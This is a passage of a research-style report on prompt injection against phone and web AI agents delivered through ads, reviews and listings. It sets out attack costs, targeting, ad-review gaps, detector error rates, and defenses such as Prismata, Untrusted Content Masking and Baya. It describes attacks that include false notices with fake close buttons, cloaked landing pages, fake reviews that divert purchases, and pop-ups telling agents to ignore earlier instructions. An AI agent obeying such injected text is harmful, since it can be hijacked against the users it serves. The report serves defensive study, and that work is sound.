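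An attacker could use the same targeting to put an injection in front of a particular person's agent. If the agent saw 10% of the ads on that phone, a hijack would take 80 impressions on average with the earlier values of *v* and *s*, which would cost 40 cents at a CPM of $5. That is trivial compared with the work of finding the ID and getting the ad approved, which only a valuable target would justify.

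The researchers recommended that networks show each ad to a minimum number of people and consider preventing an advertiser from reaching the same person several times a day. At one impression a day, the 80 impressions would take 80 days. Even that estimate assumes each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but a model that rejects an ad once will probably reject it again.

Later privacy changes have made the original method much harder on iPhones. Since 2021, Apple has required apps to get permission before they track people across other companies' apps, including through the phone's advertising ID. Garbar notes that most people refuse. In Singular's data for early 2026, only 2.8% of iOS users gave permission. The share was 4.6% in on-demand service apps and below 1.5% in shopping apps.

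Android phones still have an advertising ID unless the user deletes it, so Apple's change doesn't protect the phones on which Gemini and Doubao operate apps.

Both systems now also let people share only an approximate location with an app, which would defeat an 8-meter grid in that app. But an attacker doesn't always need an advertising ID. The 2017 researchers pointed out that someone whose neighbor lived alone could target the neighbor's house or internet address instead. Targeting by app or device model doesn't require the ID either, so the privacy changes prevent broad attacks on agents much less than they prevent tracking of individuals.

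### Filters for non-human traffic

Ad networks try not to charge advertisers for impressions and clicks that bots produce. A filter that recognized agents could in principle also keep hostile ads away from them, but many filters only adjust what advertisers are charged. Google's *About invalid traffic* states that its automated filters run after an ad has appeared. If they identify a click as invalid, Google doesn't charge for it or later credits the advertiser where possible.

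By then, the agent may already have read the ad and opened the landing page. The filter could even save the attacker money, though not much if the attacker pays per impression. If agents saw 0.1% of 100,000 impressions at a CPM of $5, a full refund for those impressions would return 50 cents of the $500 spent. An attacker who paid per click could save more, because agents might account for most of the clicks.

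Some advertisers pay for filters that try to detect bots before the advertiser bids on an impression. An attacker looking for agents wouldn't buy one. These filters also miss bots that are much easier to detect than a phone agent. A 2025 Adalytics investigation found that advertisers had paid for ads shown to bots that openly identified themselves and ran in known data centers. Some of those advertisers were spending millions of dollars a year on avoiding bots.

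An agent on its owner's phone is harder to recognize because the device, internet connection and accounts are all real. An ad SDK might find clues in the phone's lack of motion or the agent's use of a background display. SDKs recognized emulators in the splash-ad study, but the study did not test agents.

It is also unclear whether the industry should treat such an agent as a bot. Google's examples of invalid traffic include automated software that imitates human browsing, but a phone agent may be shopping for a real customer who intends to buy. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" exposure through agents as a gray area. The council accredits companies that measure advertising in the United States, so its eventual decision will influence which impressions they count as valid.

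The Media Rating Council plans to publish draft rules for AI measurement in two phases, in early 2027 and by the middle of that year (Rijo, 2026, *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*). The rules will cover invalid traffic, among other subjects. But a decision not to count agents as valid traffic wouldn't protect them unless ad networks also stopped showing them ads.

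Websites are increasingly blocking agents entirely. HUMAN Security reports that its customers blocked 17.5% of agent traffic in July 2026, nearly twice the rate in May. Blocking keeps agents away from any hostile ads on a site, but it also stops them from doing their job there.

### Comparison with malvertising

An attacker could also spend the same money on deceiving people. In the fake-captcha campaign that Guardio Labs described, a million ad impressions a day produced thousands of victims. Assuming a $5 CPM and 2,000 to 10,000 victims, the ads would have cost $0.50 to $2.50 per victim. The real CPM may have been very different, and this estimate excludes spending on accounts, landing pages and staff.

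With the illustrative values, the same million impressions would produce 125 hijacks if agents saw 0.1% of them. Malvertising would produce 16 to 80 times as many victims. Agents would have to see between 1.6% and 8% of the impressions for the agent attack to match that number. This gives criminals a good economic reason to keep targeting people for now.

However, a hijacked agent may be worth less to an attacker than one of Guardio's victims. Those victims ran a program that stole their passwords, while a hijacked agent may only open a page or add something to a cart. The next table estimates how many impressions agents would have to see for a campaign to break even at different values per hijack. It again assumes a CPM of $5, *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.25, with no account losses.

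| Result of one hijack | Value to the attacker | Share of impressions agents must see |
|---|---|---|
| Android app install, at the worldwide advertising price | $0.76 | 5.3% |
| Sale of the fake license key that Zscaler found | $3 | 1.3% |
| Android app install, at the US advertising price | $5.09 | 0.8% |
| Diverted sale, with an illustrative profit | $10 | 0.4% |
| Fraudulent payment, with an illustrative amount | $500 | 0.008% |

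The install prices, from Singular, are what legitimate advertisers pay for a new user. Someone who only wants installs has little reason to pay more than that for a hijack, since ordinary ads can provide them without the risk of a ban. An install of an app that steals money or data could be worth much more. US ads tend to cost more than the $5 in the table. At the $7.56 that developers earned from full-screen ads in December 2024, agents would have to see at least 1.2% of impressions for a US install to break even.

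The $500 payment looks extremely profitable, but agents such as Gemini are meant to stop before paying. If only one hijack in 100 led to a completed payment, the average hijack would be worth $5, and agents would have to see 0.8% of impressions for the attacker to break even. A pause before payment can therefore make the attack's profit doubtful, even if the pause sometimes fails.

The pause does less to reduce the value of a diverted sale, and a seller can divert a sale without buying ad impressions. Dishonest sellers may therefore find it profitable to target agents well before malvertisers do.

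## How far ad review and content moderation could screen out injections

These attacks can succeed only if the ad runs or the planted review or listing stays up. If ad networks and platforms stopped most injections, an attacker would have to pay for many failed attempts for each successful hijack. Google and AppLovin already ban the kind of ad that worked in the AdInject trials. However, similar ads aimed at people regularly get past Google's checks, and reviews and posts often appear before anyone checks them.

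### What happens before an ad runs

Google's review starts automatically whenever an advertiser creates or edits an ad. According to Google's *About the ad review process*, most reviews take no more than one business day. The review covers the headline, description, keywords, images, video and landing page. An ad that fails can't appear anywhere until the advertiser fixes it or wins an appeal.

Software has to make most of these decisions, because Google handles billions of ads a year. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Review Process Uses AI & Human Evaluation For Policy Violations* quotes Google's description of "a combination of Google's AI and human evaluation", and Newsday reports that thousands of people at Google write and enforce the ad policies. Google's Gemini models also factor in an account's age, its behavior and patterns across campaigns, according to heise online's *Google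 blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025*. Google may therefore be more likely to flag an injection from a week-old account than the same text from an established business.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has a similar process. Its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a review that relies mainly on automated tools, starts before the ad runs and typically takes less than 24 hours. The review may include the landing page, and Meta can check an ad again at any time. Meta warns that it may miss violations. The advertising software company LeadEnforce, citing Meta, says an ad may start running before Meta has checked it against every policy.

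Both companies also check advertisers' identities. Google suspends advertisers who give false information during verification, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Fake Info For Advertiser Verification Programs Disallowed*. Meta may demand extra verification from advertisers who behave suspiciously or work in fields that attract scammers. These checks make it harder for banned advertisers to return, but an attacker with a stolen account already has a verified identity.

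An ad vendor's long record does not guarantee that its ads are safe, either. Rijo (2026) reports in *Targeted ads delivered spyware to 45 devices through a vendor Google listed* that the research group Citizen Lab found spyware on 45 devices at the news network Al Jazeera and traced it to targeted ads from Discover-Tech, a vendor Google had listed since 2020. The spyware needed no tap from the victim. Google has since cut off the vendor.

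AppLovin, one of the two largest ad networks for Android games, publishes rules for ads but appears to have disclosed little about how it checks ads against them. San Diego County is suing the company, alleging that it showed ads for sex, gambling and cannabis in games rated for children, according to Rijo (2026), in *San Diego County sues AppLovin over adult ads in children's games*. The allegations concern which games showed the ads more than whether the ads were deceptive.

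### Rules that already cover an injection

No major ad network appears to have a rule that names AI agents. The closest rule is Google Search's spam policy, which Google extended in May 2026 to cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in search results (Bonifield, 2026, *Google updates its spam rules to include attempts to ‘manipulate’ AI*). Google can ban a website from search results for breaking that policy, but the policy doesn't cover ads in apps.

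An ad like AdInject's would already break Google's and AppLovin's rules. Google's *Misleading ad design* bans ads that resemble system warnings, look like dialog boxes or have close buttons that don't work. AppLovin's *Misleading or Deceptive Claims* bans ads that imitate system notifications or include fake close buttons. Google also bans ads, content or destinations that try to trick its reviewers, which would cover text written to make an AI reviewer approve a scam. Since 2021, Google has banned invisible characters that add nothing for users, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Ads Evasive Ad Content Policy* (2021).

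| What the attacker submits | Does an existing rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| A false notice with a fake close button | Yes, at both Google and AppLovin |
| Text in invisible characters | Yes, at Google |
| Text meant to fool an AI reviewer | Yes, at Google |
| A harmless ad that leads to a deceptive page | Yes, but the reviewer has to see the page |
| A false claim that a product is a best-seller | Yes, but the reviewer has to know it is false |
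| A true claim addressed to AI agents | Probably not |

Banning all text addressed to AI agents would add little protection. A false notice can mislead an agent without mentioning AI, and the ban would also block honest text, such as a hotel telling agents its cancellation terms. The existing rules target deception, which is a better approach. Google's wording refers to what "the user" can understand, so it would be worth adding that the same rules apply when an agent acts for the user.

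The penalties may be a bigger weakness. Google gives at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account for misleading design, and the advertiser can edit the ad and submit it again. This is fair to a business that made a mistake, but it also gives an attacker more attempts.

Even very accurate ad review gives limited protection if failed attempts are cheap. Suppose one hostile ad in 100 passes review. If every rejection cost the attacker an account worth $200, getting one ad through would cost about $20,000. If the attacker could keep using the same account, they would lose little more than the time spent on resubmissions. Google suspends accounts for repeated violations, so the real cost is probably between the two.

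### What Google's enforcement figures measure

Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. About 602 million of the ads broke the rules most closely associated with scams. Google blocked or removed 421.5 million ads for misrepresentation, which includes misleading ad design, and 1.29 billion for abuse of the ad network. An ad can count toward several categories.

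Google reports that, of the ads it blocked or removed, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. This percentage leaves out bad ads that Google never detected, so it doesn't show what share of all bad ads Google catches. Even among the ads Google did catch, people may have seen as many as 83 million before they were removed.

The figures also omit how long the scam ads ran and how many people saw them. VAB, a trade group that promotes television advertising, makes this criticism in MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026). VAB's members compete with Google for advertisers, but the criticism is correct. An attacker's expected number of hijacks depends on impressions, so a count of removed ads is a poor measure of the risk to agents.

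Google blocked 63% more ads than in 2024 but suspended 36% fewer accounts, as EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports. Google attributes an 80% fall in mistaken suspensions to identity checks and more granular enforcement. This helps legitimate advertisers but might also leave more attackers with a working account after a rejection. Identity checks may have kept some attackers from opening an account at all.

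### Thousands of deceptive ads that passed review

Researchers at New York University and Radboud University built AdLens, a system that gives an outside view of what Google's ad review misses. NYU Tandon's announcement about fake virus warnings in Google ads describes this work. The researchers used Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public archive of ads that have run.

Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*, describes the method:

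1. The researchers collected 188,834 creatives for software, phone utilities and computer hardware. Removing exact text duplicates left 112,761.
2. A language model ranked these by their similarity to known scam ads.
3. Two other models independently classified the suspicious ads, and a fourth decided the cases on which they disagreed.

AdLens found 238 scareware ads, which frighten people with invented threats, and 3,346 ads with false claims, such as an offer to locate anyone by phone number. Another 258 ads disguised their purpose or advertiser, for example by imitating a system window or showing little more than a "Continue" button. The scareware ads had over 16 million impressions in Europe, and the ads with false claims had about 89.9 million.

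The three groups together make up 3.4% of the distinct ads. That isn't an estimate for all Google ads, because the researchers chose a field full of scams and searched only ads shown in the European Economic Area. AdLens also handles ads without text poorly, and its text recognition doesn't support Cyrillic or Arabic script.

The scareware and disguised ads are the most relevant to phone agents, because many of them resemble the false notices that fooled agents. Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported* cites an ad warning that storage was nearly full and that this would cause problems installing apps. Google's rules prohibit such a warning. A false notice could therefore realistically pass review, though the archive can't show how many similar ads Google rejected.

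The most-viewed ad with a false claim had been live for more than two years and had 14.5 million impressions. If agents saw 0.1% of impressions, read half of those ads and obeyed a quarter of the ones they read, as in the earlier illustration, an injection with that many impressions would produce about 1,800 hijacks.

The researchers also reported more than 20 suspicious ads from ten thematic groups to Google, which judged that most complied with its rules. Some ads that it recognized as violations were still visible a week later, and it replied that it couldn't review one ad that was publicly visible in its own archive.

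Forty-two ads led to one malicious domain, which belonged to a campaign that spread password-stealing software through fake PDF programs. Google removed the ad that the researchers reported, but the other 41 kept running. Checking every ad with the same landing page would have been an obvious next step. Ritik Roongta, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that blocking whole domains would require constant updates because scammers often change them.

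Roongta also said the team had repeatedly contacted Google's trust and safety staff about a better reporting process and received no reply. Google does not appear to have responded to the study publicly. In its ads safety report, Google says Gemini helped it act on four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024, but that does not show whether it found the related ads.

Outside checks of this kind depend on complete ad archives. KommAustria, Austria's media regulator, found that fraudulent ads it had documented were missing from later searches, although platforms must keep ads available for at least a year.

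### ADWISE and checks inside the app

An archive shows what an advertiser submitted, which may differ from what appears on a phone. ADWISE, the system presented in *From UI to Code*, looks for rule-breaking ads inside Android apps. It first analyzes an app's code to find the elements that display ads and the routes to them. A language model then guides the system through the running app, using those routes, the app's purpose and screens from other apps where ads often appear. ADWISE then opens the ads and checks their placement, behavior and content against fixed rules.

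In a test on 100 apps, ADWISE found 133 violations, about a third more than the best earlier tool. The researchers then ran it on 2,047 apps that use Meta's ad network and found 383 violations: 200 of content rules, 97 of placement rules and 86 of rules on how ads respond to users. They reported the results to Google Play and Meta.

These results show that software can find bad ads where an agent would encounter them. But ADWISE did not look for prompt injections, and an ad slot can show a different ad each time the app loads. A clean result therefore applies only to the ads displayed during that visit. An attacker who targets ads at one country or phone model could easily escape notice.

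Testing on emulators would miss even more, because ad SDKs often withhold ads from them. Four of the seven emulators and testing tools that Wu and colleagues compared received none of the splash ads. An independent inspector therefore needs real phones or emulators that imitate them very closely.

### Why an injection should be easier to catch than a cloaked scam

Cloaking normally keeps reviewers from seeing the harmful part of a scam, but it can't hide the false notice in an AdInject-type ad because the notice is in the ad itself. A reviewer who sees the ad can reject it for that notice without guessing what the landing page will do.

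The text is also short, and an ad has little reason to describe the state of the app around it. Statements that the ad is blocking a task or that the user has to press a button to continue are rare in honest ads, so a reviewer can treat them as suspicious without understanding how any particular agent works.

Current models can probably recognize many such ads. Google had rejected two reports from the blogger behind atomic14 about an ad with a false storage warning. When the blogger showed the ad to Gemini, it flagged the ad as deceptive within seconds. This is weak evidence, because it is only one ad and the blogger already suspected it. AdLens is stronger evidence, because three of its four models came from Google's Gemma family and helped find thousands of ads that Google had let through.

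Cost doesn't seem to be the obstacle to a second check of ads. According to Help Net Security, the AdLens team paid $96 for a server and $1.57 an hour for a graphics processor, which ran for less than 12 hours. The total was under $115 for nearly 189,000 ad creatives, or about six cents per hundred. Google could therefore afford such a check, at least for the types of ads that scammers favor.

### What reviewers may not see or recognize

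Ad review depends on the reviewer and the agent seeing the same creative, and sometimes they don't. Google describes ads that show its servers a harmless creative and landing page, then change both when the ad is delivered. A network can prevent this by storing the approved creative and delivering that copy itself. It has less control when another company's server supplies the ad.

Networks also assemble some ads automatically from headlines, images and other parts that the advertiser uploads separately. Each part may look harmless to a reviewer even if a particular combination is misleading. Checking the finished combinations would solve this, but there can be very many.

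An attacker might instead put the injection on a cloaked landing page behind a harmless-looking ad. The hotel-booking experiment showed that an agent may well click such an ad if it suits the task. Google's *A new way we’re helping others track frauds and scams online* reports that scammers also use advertisers' click-tracking settings to redirect people to scareware.

Deceptive pages behind ordinary-looking ads are already common. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied advertorials, ads written to look like articles. They collected 186,000 ad addresses from news sites over five months and found more than 10,000 cases in which an ad led to a problematic advertorial. Many of these pages used fake testimonials or hid the notice that they were advertising. They also contained more text than real news articles, which would leave plenty of room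 for an injection.

Some lures would be hard to reject even if a reviewer saw everything. Fraudulent ads often use false urgency and prominent buttons beside barely visible exits, according to KommAustria, but so does a lot of legal marketing. The texts that are hardest to ban may also be less effective. In the AdInject trials, ads that only guessed at what the user wanted got clicks in less than 5% of runs, while the false notice, which is much easier to prohibit, worked far better.

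Reviewers that are language models can also fall for injections, and the scam page aimed at an AI ad reviewer was meant to exploit this. According to ForkLog, Gemini's security documentation acknowledges that no single method can guarantee resistance to indirect injection. Still, deceiving the reviewer is a different problem from deceiving the agent, because a false notice works on an agent that is trying to finish a task, while the reviewer only has to judge whether the notice is honest. Text meant to influence the reviewer is another reason to reject the ad.

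Finally, the networks review ads from the advertisers who pay them. Newsday cites an estimate that Google's advertising revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025. The few hundred dollars from one hostile campaign don't matter to a company of that size, and a reported theft would hurt it far more by damaging trust. It has a stronger incentive to avoid checks that delay or wrongly reject millions of honest ads. The networks behind the semi-drive-by ads had a more direct conflict of interest, because they earned money from the visits their own software produced.

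### Reviews, listings and posts

Reviews and posts get less scrutiny in advance than ads. Social networks normally publish a post immediately and check it afterward, using software, user complaints or both. Some app stores and marketplaces hold reviews or new listings for automated checks first. After a marketplace approves a listing, the seller can usually still edit the description.

Meta requires ads to comply with both its Advertising Standards and its Community Standards, while ordinary Facebook posts only have to comply with the Community Standards. Meta also starts reviewing ads before they run, so the same text could reach an agent sooner as a post than as an ad.

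Late checks help more in placements where content stays visible for longer. A product review can stay near the top of a page for years, so removing one that contains an injection after a week would still prevent most of the harm. Removing a social post after two days achieves little, since it may get most of its views within a day.

No platform appears to have published figures on how many injections it finds in reviews, listings or posts, or how long they stay up. The best available evidence comes from researchers' tests on planted text, in which detectors performed poorly. But a real platform has information those detectors lacked: the text itself instead of a screenshot, the account's age, its earlier posts and whether a reviewer bought the product.

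Platforms could also prevent some attacks with simple rules. In one AgentHazard test, a singer's display name imitated a button label. A music service could reject names that match labels in its own interface, and few real musicians would object. A marketplace could block listing titles that resemble system messages.

Reviews are harder to screen because they are meant to influence what people buy. A false safety recall led shopping agents in StakeBench to cancel purchases, but a genuine warning about an overheating battery is one of the most useful things a review can contain. A filter that removed every such warning would make the shop more dangerous for people. The marketplace would have to check the claim against recall notices or complaints it has received, not just analyze the text.

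### A million items with 100 injections

Even a fairly good detector can be useless when injections are rare. The detector in MIRAGE caught 58.7% of screens with planted text and also flagged 36.5% of clean ones. Suppose a platform used a detector with those rates on a million items, of which 100 contained injections:

- It would catch 100 × 0.587, or about 59 injections, and miss 41.
- It would also flag 999,900 × 0.365, or about 365,000 harmless items.

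Only one alarm in about 6,200 would be real. At 30 seconds per alarm, moderators would need about 3,000 hours to check them all, or 52 hours for each injection found. Automatically removing every flagged item would be even worse, because it would take down more than a third of all harmless items.

The table compares this with the detector in AgentHazard and three hypothetical filters.

| Detector | Injections caught | False alarms | Alarms per injection caught |
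|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE (58.7% caught, 36.5% false alarms) | 59 | 365,000 | 6,200 |
| AgentHazard (37.9%, 10.3%) | 38 | 103,000 | 2,700 |
| Hypothetical (90%, 1%) | 90 | 10,000 | 112 |
| Hypothetical (90%, 0.1%) | 90 | 1,000 | 12 |
| Hypothetical (90%, 0.01%) | 90 | 100 | 2 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate matters much more here than catching the last few injections. If the filter that catches 90% of injections with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 99% instead, moderators would still get about 102 alarms for each injection found.

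The figure of 100 injections is an assumption, since nobody knows how common they are in reviews or ads. Even if there were 10,000 in the million items, only about one in 63 alarms from the MIRAGE detector would be real, which is too few for automatic removal.

The same false-alarm rate is easier to tolerate for ads than for user reviews. Advertisers already expect to wait up to a day, and they can appeal. At $20 an hour, a 30-second human check costs about 17 cents, which is trivial for a $500 campaign that produces 100,000 impressions. Spending that much on a user review that 50 people will read is much harder to justify.

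### What a purpose-built filter could do better

A filter designed for ad networks or marketplaces should do better than the detectors in the table, which were general models that judged screenshots. It could read the original text, be trained on labeled examples of injections and honest content, and combine its result with what the company knows about the account. Developers could also set its threshold to keep false alarms tolerable.

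Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well such a filter works on in-app ads, reviews or listings. Injection detectors have done poorly in other settings. The two Meta detectors did about as well as guessing on emails with false claims of authorization, and the scanner in *MobileWorldSafety* added little protection beyond that of a simple warning.

An AdInject-type ad should be easier to detect than those emails, because a false close button breaks the rules regardless of what anyone has authorized. AdLens suggests a workable design in which a lightweight first pass checks every creative and several models examine the suspicious ones. However, it screens for scams, so its results don't provide a detection rate for injections.

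A network could also test how agents respond to an ad instead of checking its wording. It could show each new ad to several popular agents while they work on unrelated tasks, in a closed system where clicks have no effect. Legitimate ads should rarely get clicks, just as the coffee ad got none in the AdInject trials. Even if an agent clicked a malicious ad only 24% of the time, ten independent runs would have a 94% chance of producing at least one click.

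Such a test would miss ads that work only on a particular task or on a model the ad network hasn't included, as well as ads whose content changes after approval. It would be much less useful for product listings, because an agent that chooses the listed product may be doing what the user asked.

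## Prismata and Untrusted Content Masking, defenses that mark what strangers wrote

Prismata and Untrusted Content Masking, both from July 2026, sort the parts of a page by who wrote them, then limit what strangers' text can make an agent do. Unlike a filter, they don't have to judge whether each ad or review is honest, which is hard because a good false notice looks much like a real one. They treat hostile and genuine reviews the same way, so clever wording doesn't lift the limits. Researchers designed both systems for websites, where the page's code reveals far more about authorship than a phone screenshot does.

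### Cross-site prompting

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) uses the term "cross-site prompting" for attacks in which a stranger's text on a legitimate website takes over a visiting agent. The name comes from cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a stranger inserts harmful code into a legitimate page and the visitor's browser runs it. Websites defend against scripting by stripping code out of comments and confining ads to isolated frames. Neither measure stops cross-site prompting, because the attack consists of ordinary words, and words in an isolated frame still reach the agent's model.

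In one example, Alice asks her agent to order a bow tie, and Eve has posted a review that tells agents to reset the shopper's password. Buying a bow tie doesn't require the account settings, so a defense could block them. This is difficult because a web agent's action is typically just a command such as "click element 101". Depending on the page, that click might buy the tie, reply to Eve's review or open an ad.

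To decide which parts of the page are safe, the defense's model has to read the page, including Eve's review, so it can end up following the injected instructions itself. Villa and Tan call this the web entanglement problem.

### How Prismata sorts a page

A web page is a tree of nested elements, such as a button inside a panel inside a section. Prismata relies on what Villa and Tan call the critical path, the chain of elements from the top of the tree down to one button, link or form field. Eve's review is usually on a different branch from the password button, so a model given only the button's path doesn't receive the review.

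Prismata filters each view of the page before the agent gets it:

1. A model reads only the user's task and decides whose content the agent needs. The choices are the site's developer, its users, the sellers it hosts, and outside parties such as advertisers.
2. For each button, link and field, a model reads the task and the critical path and decides whether the task requires that element.
3. A model works down the tree one layer at a time and labels who wrote each part, without seeing the layers below. If it meets a sign such as the heading "Reviews", everything underneath gets the lower level of trust, and no later label can raise it. This rule follows a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977.
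4. Ordinary code deletes the strangers' content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. It also rejects any click on an element that is off limits.

If the second and third steps disagree, the stricter result applies. To mislead both, an attacker needs text on the path to a useful button, with no earlier sign that strangers' content begins there.

Such spots seem to be rare. Villa and Tan surveyed 5,664 pages and found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1,086 had anything beneath them that an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those, about 0.1% of all the pieces, lacked an earlier sign. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, and the other 15 were buttons and other controls.

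Language models did the labeling for this survey, so the count includes their mistakes. The count also measures how often hostile text could reach Prismata's labeling models at a decisive moment, not how often those models are right. In a separate check on 20 page views, a human expert reviewed the elements that six models left available and agreed with more than 93% of each model's choices. A single dangerous button among the remaining elements could still be enough for an attack.

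### Prismata against hostile pop-ups

Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, with an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. The attacks were pop-up ads, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked or filled in the hostile content.

| Text of the pop-up | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, with Prismata | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, with Prismata |
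|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pop-up | – | – | 29.9 | 26.6 |
| Offer of a shortcut | 63.9 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 24.4 |
| False statement that the task is complete | 92.5 | 0 | 2.3 | 24.8 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 100 | 0 | 0 | 19.9 |

On average, Prismata cut attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%. In its tests, pop-ups that told the unprotected agent to ignore earlier instructions worked every time, although a similar order got no clicks in the AdInject trials. The pop-ups in the Prismata tests also mentioned the user's task, which may explain the difference.

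When there was no attack, the agent using Prismata failed about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Model requests for a set of 20 tasks took about 69 minutes in total instead of 27, and cost 47% more even though Prismata reused many of its earlier labels.

Pop-up ads are an easy test for Prismata because hardly any task needs them, so it can delete them. A second test, with text planted on a code-sharing site and a forum, provides little evidence because only 1 of 42 attacks succeeded even without the defense. Prismata filters only text, so an agent that received the page as an image would still see everything.

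### What an agent sees under Untrusted Content Masking

Prismata has to infer who wrote each part of a page. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on the website's owner to mark every element whose content they can't vouch for, such as reviews, sellers' names and ads. One rule can cover every review on a site, which reduces the work. The researchers needed 15 to 30 rules each for GitLab (a site where programmers share code), Booking.com and Reddit.

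Software then covers each marked element with a placeholder that shows little more than an identifier, such as "merchant-name:3". The placeholders are in the page itself, so they also appear in screenshots. The agent can see where the reviews are but can't read them.

If the agent needs information from a review, it sends a question to a second model, which can read the covered text but can't operate the website. The agent must choose the form of the answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list. Software rejects an answer in any other form. A review can still make the second model answer "yes" when the truth is "no", but it can't send the agent an instruction to open another website. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element and offer at most ten options in a list, which makes it hard to piece the hidden text together.

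### The guarantee and its price

The masking guarantees that text in a marked area can't put a new instruction in front of the agent, even if the attacker completely controls the second model's answers. Three conditions have to hold:

- The website's owner is honest.
- Every untrusted element has the right label.
- No bug lets a stranger's text escape from its marked area.

The guarantee comes from this design, and the attack test adds only modest support. The researchers tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 against 12 strengthened attacks on GitLab. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defense, 8% with a warning in the agent's instructions, and never with masking. When the researchers deliberately left the hostile text unmarked, the attacks succeeded 6% of the time. With so few attacks, 6% and 8% are practically the same, so one missing label can reduce the protection to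 roughly that of a warning.

The researchers tested masking on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. Three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which they attribute to less clutter on the page.

On a copy of GitLab, some tasks failed because they required a name or a sentence from the covered text. The agent could complete these only if the user read and approved the text. Checking one name this way is reasonable, but checking 50 reviews would be tedious.

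Few websites have such labels today, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested automatic labeling. They removed all the text from pages and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer from the structure where strangers' content would appear. The model missed no types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% of them on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. Labels this accurate would protect an agent from many injections, but the guarantee holds only if every label is right.

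### Reviews that the agent has to read

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate planning from reading even more strictly. Their agent, Baya, writes a complete program for the task before it receives any content from the live site. The program can use only operations, such as searching for products, from a fixed list that the researchers assembled by hand for each site. Strangers' text can supply a value or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add an operation.

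Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary browser agent. In 84 attack cases, Baya never took a step toward the attacker's goal with any of three models. The browser agent took such steps 25.5% of the time but never fully achieved the attacker's goal.

When a user asks for a summary of a product's reviews, Baya's program can fetch the reviews, pass them to a model that has no tools, and show the user the result. A hostile review can't make the agent buy or post anything, but it can make the summary false because the model still has to read it. Chow and colleagues call this outcome manipulation and exclude it from what Baya defends against. Villa and Tan likewise leave fake reviews to the platforms' moderators.

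That leaves out the attack most useful to a dishonest seller, diverting a sale, which usually succeeded in StakeBench. If the user asks for the best-reviewed speaker, the agent's permissions allow it to buy the one that a fake review recommends.

Masking limits some of this distortion because the second model reads each review separately. Suppose 30 of 40 reviews are favorable. Adding one hostile review raises the favorable share from 75% to 76%, whereas a model that read all 41 together might obey an instruction in that review to call every one favorable. Separate reading helps much less when the agent is checking for warnings. If it asks whether any review mentions a safety recall, a single false "yes" may be enough to make it cancel the purchase.

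Few of Baya's tasks depended on this kind of reading, as only 11 of its 627 programs passed website content to a model while running. Phone errands such as choosing a restaurant probably depend on reviews more often than Baya's tasks, many of which involved managing code or running a shop.

Chow and colleagues also compared the two defenses on GitLab, where neither let an attack through. Agents completed 92.9% of 154 tasks with Baya and 75.3% with masking. But Baya would be harder to bring to phones because it needs a reliable list of operations for every app. Apple's App Intents could provide such a list where developers offer enough actions, but an agent that taps through arbitrary apps has nothing similar.

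### What a phone would have to supply

Most phone agents work mainly from screenshots, according to *PriMobiBench* (2026), a study of how these agents expose private information. When an app draws a product page, its code takes the reviews from a particular place in the shop's data, and the ad SDK fills a particular rectangle. The screenshot doesn't record where its contents came from, so labels marking what strangers wrote would have to come from an earlier step.

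| Party | What it would have to supply |
|---|---|
| App developer | A label on every element that shows text or images from users or sellers |
| Ad network | The exact area of each ad, and a reliable command for closing it |
| Maker of the operating system | The labeled areas with every screenshot, and software that enforces the limits |

The operating system could then cover the ads before the agent receives the screenshot and block any taps the agent makes inside them. *CAPED* (2026) describes a related system that decides which parts of a phone's screen to send to an agent's model. It is designed for privacy, but a similar layer could hold back ads.

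A full-screen ad would still block the app after it was covered, and the agent would have no visible way to close it. The ad network would therefore need to supply a closing command that the operating system could trigger. This command would also defeat AdInject's trick, because the agent would no longer have to search the ad for a button.

The label would also have to apply to any page the ad opened. Otherwise, a semi-drive-by ad could take the agent from a masked area of the screen to an unmarked landing page containing injected instructions.

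Ad SDKs should label every ad all the time, not only while an agent is working. If the operating system signaled an SDK to start labeling, the signal would also reveal when an agent was using the phone. Advertisers can't easily get that information now, and having it would make hostile ads much easier to target at agents.

Treating unlabeled content as untrusted would hide most of the screen in today's apps, but trusting it would let attackers exploit every app whose developer forgot a label. Phone makers could start with ads, since a few SDKs supply many of them and most tasks don't require reading them.

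### The first labels

Labeling of untrusted content has begun on the web. Google is testing WebMCP in Chrome, a way for websites to offer agents defined tools instead of making them click through pages. Google (2026) advises developers to mark a tool as untrusted if it returns content from users or outside sources. Chromium (2026), the open-source code behind Chrome, already contains a field for this mark. But the mark applies to a tool's output, so it doesn't identify an ad or a review in a screenshot.

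The marking is also only advisory. Google (2026) recommends that agent developers wrap marked text in special characters or encode it, and tell the model not to follow instructions inside it. Google acknowledges that this can't guarantee safety. The model still reads the hostile text, as it did in the AdInject trials, where most warnings had little effect.

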